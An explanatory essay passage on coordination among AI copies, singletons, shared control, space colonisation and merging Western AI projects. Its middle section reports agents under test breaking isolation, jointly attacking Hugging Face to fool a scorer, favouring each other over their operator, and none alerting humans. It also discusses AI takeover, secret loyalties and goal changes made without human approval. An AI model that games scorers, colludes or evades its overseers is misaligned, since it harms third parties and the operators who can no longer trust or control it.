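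If each copy cares only about its own work, the copies are in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and running the same program doesn't change the payoffs. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives an example of how identical goals can conflict. Two AIs may both have the goal "I want high reward", but "I" refers to a different AI for each. A developer who wants copies to act as one agent therefore has to give them a goal about the world, such as a large harvest, rather than a goal about themselves, such as being the copy that brings in the most grain.

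Selfish copies might still cooperate if each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will make the same choice. A's expected payoff is then −1.2 if it shares and −1.8 if it grabs. Sharing has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a match is above 75%.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under *evidential decision theory*, where the value of an action depends on what the agent would expect to happen after learning that it had taken that action. Under *causal decision theory*, only the action's effects matter. A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A should grab, and two selfish copies that both follow this theory end up with −2 each.

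### When copies with the same goal go wrong

Copies that want the same outcome can still get in each other's way if they know different things. They can also fail to coordinate when they know the same things. Suppose two copies manage neighbouring parts of a power grid, and exactly one of them should shut down a faulty line. The city loses power if both do, and the line catches fire if neither does. Two identical copies with identical information will do the same thing, so they will fail. If each flips a coin, they get it right only half the time. A simple rule, such as letting the copy with the lower serial number act, solves the problem, but the copies have to know the rule and each other's numbers.

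Further training is harder to deal with. A copy that runs a hospital has to learn different things from one that runs a shipyard, and some of that learning may change what it wants. If a singleton retrained a million copies for different jobs and the training altered the goals of one in 10,000, 100 copies would no longer share the singleton's goals.

As in the earlier example of 11 stored records, a singleton could protect its original values by comparing stored copies of them and repairing any that differed. But working copies of the singleton should differ, because they learn different skills and facts. The singleton would have to distinguish changes in goals from changes in knowledge, and a copy whose goals had changed might have good reason to hide it.

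There is still a good argument that AIs would escape most of the coordination problems that limit large human organisations. Officials and managers pursue their own interests at the organisation's expense, and the temptation tends to grow with the organisation. Rules and inspections limit the damage, but they cost money and slow everyone down. Copies of an AI with the same goals would need far fewer of these controls. They could also exchange the internal states of their neural networks at terabytes a second, while people exchange a few ambiguous words a second.

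In an organisation where each manager supervises ten people, orders pass through about six layers to reach a million workers. If each layer carries out 95% of what the layer above intended, about 74% of the original intention survives, compared with more than 99% if each layer carries out 99.9%. With that accuracy, an AI organisation could keep growing well beyond the size at which a human one would become unmanageable.

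The argument assumes that the copies have the same goals and keep them. Fast communication helps a copy explain its goals, but it doesn't make another copy share them. The receiving copy also has to use computing power to understand a message, and it has to know that the message is genuine.

### What 700 agents did together

Some of the best evidence on how large groups of similar AI agents behave comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one OpenAI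 research model, and most or all of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent had its own task to pass. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and a general way to fool the automated scorer would have helped every stuck agent. Such a method is a *public good*, something that benefits everyone in a group, including those who do nothing to provide it. Groups of people often fail to produce public goods because each person hopes others will do the work.

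METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, noticed no free-riding of this kind. Agents tended to prefer work that might help with their own tasks, but they freely gave away discoveries that no longer helped them and very rarely asked for anything in return. Some risked their own tasks in experiments to get information for the others. When the attack began, more than 90% of the agents that had been in contact for at least four hours soon joined it.

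Some of the sacrifices were smaller than they look. Organisers often recruited agents that had little time left or believed they could no longer pass, and pressured those that hesitated. One agent that thought it could still pass called off its experiment because it put the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20% and expected little benefit. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. They listed getting information about the scorer as a motive for 97 and helping the other agents as a motive for 21, although METR did not check these classifications closely.

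The agents were nearly identical but still had plenty of trouble working together. They duplicated one another's efforts and changed files that others were relying on. One allowed only 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. Within a few days, the agents had invented much of the organisation they needed. They named owners for shared projects, let agents call a halt or veto a proposal, and signed important messages so that others could check who had sent them. One agent became a kind of manager and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

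Agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense. METR thinks it may have helped that the sender and receiver were the same or similar models working on similar problems.

This doesn't prove that copies naturally act as one agent. A researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could explain why they were willing to help. METR also used AI agents to read most of the records, and warns that the agents reading them may have exaggerated how well coordinated the attack was.

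The agents were loyal to one another rather than to the company running them. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions, but METR found only one that refused outright to take part and none that tried to alert a human. If a ruler's power depended on a million copies of one AI, the copies might cooperate extremely well with one another but not with the ruler.

### Playing against yourself

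Laboratory games show less cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of language models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each round, each player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players split it equally. A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, but the other player also gets 0.8. Each player ends the round with 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes anything.

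A model that cared about the total payoff should contribute everything, whoever the other player is. The researchers told each model in some games that it was playing against another AI agent, and in others that it was playing against itself. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, all four models contributed less when told they were playing against themselves, by 0.4 to 2.8 points a round.

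Models told to act selfishly may have responded in the opposite way. In games between two selfish players, the paper's table shows contributions rising by two to three points, but its text says they fell. When the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the rules every round, most of the differences shrank to less than a point, and some changed direction.

The researchers deceived the models in these games, since the other player was always a different model. The results therefore show how a model acts when it *believes* it is facing itself. A singleton's copies would act on the same kind of belief, which did not reliably produce cooperation in these models.

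Better reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models tend to become free-riders in public goods games. By Long and Teplica's summary, models such as OpenAI's o1 often defected in that study, while models without such reasoning mostly cooperated. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models were also less willing to enforce norms, and that groups with more of them earned less.

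All these models are much weaker than the ones in the Hugging Face incident, which reasoned at length and still helped one another. The difference may come from training or from the situation. A player in a points game can see that it would score more by keeping its points, whereas an agent stuck on an impossible task had little to gain by keeping its ideas to itself.

### When people share control

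If several groups of people jointly controlled a dominant AI system, they might fight over what orders to give it, even if its copies worked together perfectly.

Suppose three factions share control, the system produces 100 units a year, and any two factions can change its instructions. If they start with equal shares, two of them can agree to take 50 units each and leave the other with nothing. The excluded faction can then offer one of those two 60 units and keep 40, and that faction will want to accept. No division is stable, because whenever one faction gets anything, the other two could split all 100 units and both be better off.

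Requiring all three factions to agree would protect each one's share, but it would also let any of them block an urgent repair until the others made concessions. The factions might agree in advance that some changes need only two votes, but they would then have to agree on which changes.

A faction might also try to take sole control. If success would give it all 100 units and failure would give it nothing, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is better than one in three. The threshold is lower if the faction fears that a rival will seize control first. If it thinks there is a 40% chance of that, waiting is worth only 20 units, and a 21% chance of success is enough.

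Shared rule over a dominant power has ended before with one ruler removing the others. In 43 BC, Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus took joint control of the Roman state. Octavian forced Lepidus out seven years later and had defeated Antony by 30 BC.

An AI could make such an arrangement more stable than it was in Rome. The factions could have it built to refuse any order that broke their agreement and to report any plot. But they would all have to trust whoever built it, because the builder could make it secretly loyal to one faction, which would then win. They could instead agree on a compromise and give up the power to change it, as the merging AIs did, but then they couldn't correct any mistakes in it.

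A struggle of this kind need not end the singleton. If the system stays intact and obeys the winner, a single power remains. If the factions can each take some of the data centres and weapons, the world goes back to having several powers.

### Governing at a distance

A singleton that controlled the Earth would soon have to decide what to do about space. A signal takes about three to 22 minutes to reach Mars. That delay would hardly matter to a human government, but to an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, 20 minutes would be like two weeks.

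The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, and nothing can travel faster than light, so a colony there would wait about eight and a half years for Earth to answer a report. If the colony's industry doubled every year, it would by then be about 360 times as large as when it sent the report. A signal would take around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

*What can we say about the cosmic host?*, an essay on how advanced civilisations might cooperate, draws on earlier work to suggest that a government is likely to function over interstellar distances only if it is either small, covering a few star systems, or large with very simple rules that can stay the same for a very long time. A large government would need such lasting rules because even telling everyone about a new treaty might take thousands of years.

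A singleton could try to avoid the problem by sending out copies of itself. If the copies kept the same goals, they would do what the centre wanted without waiting for orders. They could then still count as a single agency by Bostrom's definition.

But the copies could not easily check on one another. If a copy's goals changed on Earth, the singleton could repair it within minutes, but a changed copy around another star would have years to build up an industry before anyone at home noticed. If each colony had a 1% chance of changing its goals in any thousand years, and the singleton had 1,000 colonies, about 100 of them would have changed after 10,000 years.

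### The race for the stars

Colonies that stop sharing goals may compete for new territory. In Hanson's model of this race, selection matters more than anyone's plans. Whoever reaches new territory first sends out the next wave of settlers, so the frontier fills with those who sacrifice the most for speed.

Suppose several colonists race to claim a region worth 100 units, and each one's chance of getting it equals its share of the total spending. With two colonists, each does best by spending 25, and the race uses up half of the region's value. With ten, each spends 9, and the race uses up 90%. They would all be better off drawing lots, but a colonist who suspected that the others would race anyway would race too.

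A singleton could hold back such a race among its colonies, as long as very few of them changed. Suppose one colony in 1,000 starts putting expansion above everything else. Each generation, an expansionist colony founds three new ones while an ordinary colony founds two. After about 17 generations, the expansionists are as numerous as the rest.

*What can we say about the cosmic host?* describes an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that even if a civilisation agrees not to expand, small splinter groups will be able to launch their own missions once the cost is low enough. The civilisation may then expand after all, just to stop these groups and other rivals from claiming everything first.

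### Does defence win in space?

How much a rival colony matters depends on whether it could do any damage. One view is that once a colony is established, defence has a large advantage across interstellar distances. Suppose people on Earth see a hostile colony at the nearest star and immediately send a fleet at half the speed of light. The fleet arrives almost 13 years after the events that provoked it. By then, the colony's industry is about 7,000 times as large if it has doubled every year.

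If defence does beat offence, a power that kept its rivals' ships from leaving the solar system could end up with nearly everything beyond it, even if it never defeated those rivals on Earth. But it might have to enforce the ban for thousands or even millions of years, until its own colonies were too well established for anyone to remove.

Other considerations favor the attacker. A one-tonne object moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 3 billion tonnes of TNT, and a planet can't dodge it. If someone fired such an object at Earth from the nearest star, people on Earth would see the launch more than four years before the impact. If it moved at 99% of the speed of light, they would have about 16 days' warning. A defender could spread its industry across thousands of small, moving habitats, but it would have to do so before the attack.

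The Dark Forest hypothesis is an extreme view of the danger of attack. It holds that civilisations that meet tend to end up in large-scale conflict, so the safest policy is to hide and stay silent. Nobody has evidence about interstellar war, and whether the hypothesis holds could change with technology.

If defence is easier than attack, a singleton and an independent colony at another star could ignore each other. If attack is easier, each has reason to fear the other and perhaps to strike first, and because light takes years to travel between them, each can see only what the other was doing years ago. A singleton that expected this might refuse to let anyone settle another star.

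A singleton could not make that decision for aliens. Bostrom thinks the observable universe is large enough to contain other civilisations, but that it is far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that it does. Failing to detect any would not settle the matter. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* lists several reasons why advanced civilisations might be hard to detect, including a theory that they stay almost inactive for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. A singleton might therefore never be sure that it was one, and might keep arming against rivals that didn't exist.

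### Cooperation without contact

Some civilisations may be too far away for any signal ever to pass between them and Earth. They and Earth could not fight, trade or make threats in the usual way, so each could be a singleton, but some philosophers think they could still cooperate.

Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory, made the best-known argument in 2017. It extends the reasoning of the two selfish copies. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents that make decisions in much the same way as a singleton on Earth. If the singleton gives something up to help others, its decision is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same, and some of them will be helping to bring about things the singleton values. The idea is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

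Suppose each civilisation can give up 1 unit of what it values to create 3 units for the others, which they share equally. If one civilisation's decision to cooperate raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by Δ, that civilisation can expect to receive 3Δ units in return, so cooperating is worthwhile only if Δ is above one-third. The number of civilisations doesn't matter, because when there are more givers, each gift is also split among more recipients.

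The main objection is that the link between decisions may be far too weak. An AI built by humans and one built by aliens might reason very differently. If Δ were 0.01, the singleton would give up 1 unit and expect 0.03 in return. Weak links would be enough only if one act could benefit everyone at once without the benefit being divided, for instance if every civilisation cared about preventing suffering wherever it occurred. The argument also does not apply to an agent that follows causal decision theory, since helping has no effect on what distant strangers do.

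Bostrom uses the term *cosmic host* for the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. These could be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a computer simulation that contains the Earth, or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite.

The members of the host might agree on norms without meeting, if each predicts what the others will do and adjusts its own behaviour accordingly. In the same way, they could influence places they cannot reach. For example, a distant civilisation might protect something that a singleton on Earth values, only if it predicts that the singleton behaves decently. A singleton that understood this would have a selfish reason to behave decently, even though the two had never communicated.

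Bostrom concludes that people have moral and practical reasons to build any superintelligence so that it respects such norms. He thinks an AI with easily satisfied goals would make a better neighbour, because it would lose little by sharing the universe and would have little reason to gamble on taking everything.

Bostrom's paper is a draft in outline form, and it depends on many assumptions all being true. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* identifies five. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a recognisable sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the universe at large. Some of those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to find out what they are. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%.

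The last assumption may be the weakest. Deferring to the host is of little practical use to a singleton that can only guess what the host wants, having never observed it. The essay also points out that a rule one party can impose on everyone else with almost no effort is domination rather than a norm. If the host were that powerful, obeying it might be prudent, but the moral reasons to do so would be weaker.

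### People under a singleton

People under a superintelligent singleton would still face cooperation problems with one another. They might overfish a lake, or compete for the singleton's favour. If it handed out a fixed amount of wealth to whoever pleased it most, people could waste much of their lives trying to please it, just as rival colonists waste resources on faster ships. The singleton could prevent this, but it might not care enough to, or might find people easier to manage when they competed.

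People's relationship with the singleton itself would differ from cooperation among equals, which lasts partly because each can punish the other for cheating, or leave. People could neither punish nor escape a singleton that needed nothing from them and controlled every place they might go. They would have nothing to bargain with, so how well they lived would depend on what the singleton wanted, and especially on whether it cared about them.

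Rebellion against an ordinary dictator is often a Stag Hunt. A large enough crowd can bring the ruler down, but anyone who rebels alone gets arrested, so people stay at home unless they expect others to join them. If a singleton could defeat any number of people, rebelling together would leave them no better off than all staying at home. The situation would then fail the first condition for a social dilemma, which is that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection (*R* > *P*).

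## Is one dominant power safer than several, and what should people work on?

Clifton considers a unipolar outcome better at first sight for preventing cooperation failures, because people under a singleton would be safe from wars between great powers. They could do little, however, if the singleton treated them badly.

Clifton's doubts come from research on states. In 1964, the political scientists Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued that war becomes less likely as the number of great powers rises, partly because each has to divide its attention among more rivals. Kenneth Waltz argued in the same year that a world with two superpowers was more stable. Neither side could study a world with one ruler, since there has never been one, but their dispute shows that fewer powers are not obviously safer.

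Bostrom points out that a state that goes bad ruins part of a civilisation, while a singleton that goes bad ruins all of it. States also correct one another, but a bad singleton would have nothing outside it to correct it. A badly run country may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, or face intervention from abroad. It may also import better technology, and its people can see from other countries that life could be different.

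Suppose that each year a good government has a 2% chance of turning bad, and a bad one has an 8% chance of recovering because of outside pressure. In the long run, about a fifth of governments will be bad at any time. A singleton with the same 2% annual risk and no chance of recovery has only a 13% chance of still being good after a century. If its annual risk were 0.1%, the chance would be 90%. One power could therefore be the safer choice if it started out good and was far more stable than ordinary governments.

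### If only one AI in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several powers would be safer than one. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number of superintelligences survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. They would rather be certain of having some advocates than depend on one AI. They add that humans might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

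The argument works best if each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%. But developers often use similar methods and data, so a flaw that makes one AI misaligned may make the others misaligned too. If the ten are so alike that either all or none are aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is only 10%.

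Making more copies of a model doesn't raise the chance that at least one model is aligned. With three separately developed models, that chance is 27%, even if there are a million copies of them. Among the nearly identical agents in the Hugging Face incident, METR found only one that refused outright to join the attack.

An advocate is also of little use if it is too weak to help. The table shows the chance that enough of the ten AIs are aligned to protect people, depending on how many are needed.

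| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | Ten separate gambles | Ten AIs that are all alike | One AI in sole control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% | 10% |

If people need at least three of the ten AIs to be aligned, they are better off relying on a single AI. The number they need matters even more in a larger population. With 100 AIs whose alignment is independent, the chance that at least five are aligned is 98%, but the chance that at least 20 are is only 0.2%.

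An aligned minority with a tenth of the total power would probably lose an open war. By the conflict formula used earlier, with *m* = 2, it has about a 1% chance of beating the other nine-tenths. It could do much better if its opponents were divided. If two misaligned blocs held 46% and 44% of the power, the aligned 10% could give either one a majority and ask for people's safety in return. But the two blocs could make a deal with each other and ignore the minority.

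Even when each AI is likely to be aligned, the number of AIs matters less than whether the aligned ones can stop the others, which depends on the offence-defence balance. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with an independent 90% chance of being aligned. If aligned AIs can contain the rest whenever they make up at least half of the ten, people are almost certain to be safe. If a single misaligned AI can kill everyone, for example with an engineered virus, people are safe only if all ten are aligned, which has a 35% chance. With one AI in sole control, the chance of safety would be 90%.

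Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in long wars between AIs, and that if such wars are likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single AI might be safer. If wars between AIs had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, people's chance of survival would fall below 10% after about 230 years. Even the 10% gamble would then look better, provided that a good singleton stayed good. If the annual risk were 0.01%, survival odds would take about 23,000 years to fall that far.

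Steering towards several powers has another difficulty. Measures that stop a misaligned AI from taking over, such as strong computer security or keeping the race close, also stop an aligned one from disabling its misaligned rivals. Suppose precautions cut the leading AI's chance of taking over from 60% to 20%. If the leader has a 10% chance of being aligned, the precautions prevent 36 bad takeovers and four good ones in every 100 cases. If it has a 90% chance, those numbers are reversed. Whether the precautions are worthwhile also depends on how dangerous a world with several powers would be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept this, and say that readers who think one power is safer can reverse their recommendations.

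### One AI project or several?

One practical version of this dispute is whether the United States and its allies should merge their leading AI companies into one project. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build advanced AI. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks in September 2026, cites both as examples of nuclear comparisons that it argues are misdirecting AI policy.

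Some people on the left want the government to take over AI companies for a different reason. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants to keep it out of the hands of a few rich owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, published soon after, he stresses that he wants the government to seize the companies, not rescue them. Public ownership wouldn't require merging the companies, since a government could own several and let them compete.

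Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the case for a merger. The most obvious benefit is that Western companies would stop racing one another. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 2, an enmity of 0.5 and public capabilities, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 45% to 23%. But if the merger makes the remaining two teams more hostile, raising enmity to 1, the chance only falls to 42%.

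A merger would also give one project all the companies' computing power. This could make the race with China less intense, because a larger American lead would leave more time to slow down later. By Kokotajlo's guess about computing power, combining three equal companies would make research about 1.7 times as fast. If China kept its old pace, a seven-month American lead would grow to almost 16 months within a year. But China might respond with its own merger. If its research sped up by the same factor, it would reach the present American level in only four months. Forethought adds that a project set up to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, however large its lead.

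Security could improve because there would be fewer systems to protect. If three projects each have a 10% annual chance of losing a model to thieves, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses a model in a given year is about 27%. A single project would be safer if it kept its own risk below that, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop small groups from stealing models than to stop China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive to try.

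Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competitors can expose one another's misconduct, and they have a commercial reason to sell their best systems widely. Without competitors, a project could more easily keep its best AI for itself or build a secret loyalty into it. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can oversee one project more closely than several. Congress could limit what the project was allowed to do, or require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models. But a very powerful project might ignore these rules more easily than a company can ignore competitors who could take its customers.

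Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain. It expects regulation to control much of the racing between Western companies, and notes that they sometimes compete on safety too. The answer could change if regulation failed, or if one company was about to pull far ahead anyway, since a merger would then add less to the concentration of power.

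An international project could reduce the danger that one country would use AI against the others. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for one. But a joint project would still put a great deal of power in one place. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it.

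### How much should a likely singleton change priorities?

The case for ignoring conflicts among many AIs depends on how likely a singleton is. Suppose a research project would prevent 100 units of harm if power stayed divided and none if a singleton formed. If the chance of a singleton is 70%, the project would prevent 30 units of harm on average.

Even after that large discount, the project would be better than one that prevented 25 units of harm in every future, and it would stay better until the chance of a singleton passed 75%. At 90%, its expected value would be 10 units, and at 99% it would be 1. Calling the project irrelevant requires near-certainty that there will be a singleton, which none of the published estimates supports.

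The calculation also leaves out the good that some research on conflict would do even if a singleton eventually forms. Better ways to make credible agreements could prevent a war during the race, and could also help factions that share control of a singleton to keep the peace. If the project prevented 40 units of harm even in futures that end in a singleton, its expected value would rise from 30 units to 58.

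Other work changes how likely each future is. Suppose a better method of checking treaties would lower the chance of a singleton from 70% to 65%. If an average future with several powers is worth 60 units and an average singleton is worth 40, the shift adds 1 unit of expected value. If the values are reversed, it subtracts 1 unit. The method might still be worth developing for other benefits, such as making the race safer, but the value of this shift depends on whether one power is better than several.

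The safest choice is work that helps whether one dominant power or several would be better. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about merging AI projects, and would rather improve both kinds of future than push for one central project. Secure AI systems and audits for secret loyalties are useful however many projects there are.

### What research groups have chosen

Andrew Critch and David Krueger made an influential case for studying situations with more than one AI or user in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They distinguish situations by whether one or many people are giving instructions to one or many AI systems. They argue that methods that let several parties share control of an AI could give those parties less reason to race. The argument also applies to a singleton, which might have to serve many governments or billions of people.

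Critch and Krueger kept to the same theme in their later work. Critch wrote the story about automated companies that use up what people need to survive, and Krueger co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, published the report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues. The foundation expects AI agents working for different people to interact more and more, and it thinks that making each agent safe on its own won't necessarily make their interactions safe. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, was mainly about giving AI systems the skills to cooperate, but by 2025 Hammond and colleagues were also warning about collusion.

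The Center on Long-Term Risk has changed its priorities more. It aims to reduce *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, so it cares most about the worst futures. This focus can justify work on conflict even if a singleton is likely. For example, if futures with several powers had a 30% chance of happening and contained on average ten times as much suffering as futures with a singleton, they would account for about 81% of expected suffering.

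Clifton's 2020 agenda was mostly about conflict between AI systems. Clifton stepped down as director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025, and the organisation's *2025 Plans* put most of its research effort into experiments with language models. According to the plans, many promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and other safety researchers. The organisation's *Research* page says that the 2020 agenda still influences its priorities, but that a list of priority areas from the same year is out of date.

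Most of the Center on Long-Term Risk's current work is on two subjects. One is how language models acquire malicious *personas*, or characters. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions in up to half of cases. The center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* says that malicious personas are especially worrying for anyone trying to prevent s-risks. This research would be just as useful if a singleton formed, since a malicious AI with no rivals could do enormous harm. The other subject is whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful, which the center has studied with support from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

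The other subject is safe Pareto improvements, changes in bargaining that leave every side better off. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, expects advanced AIs to adopt them without outside help, but is not confident enough to rely on it. Suppose AIs would adopt them in 90% of futures with several powers, and research could get them to do so in a fifth of the rest. The research would then make a difference in 2% of those futures, or 0.6% of all futures if the chance of a singleton is 70%. That could still be worth a few researchers' time if the wars it prevented were terrible enough.

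DiGiovanni worries most about early decisions that accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval as a precaution. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal that could make later threats harmless. The developers could easily avoid this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.
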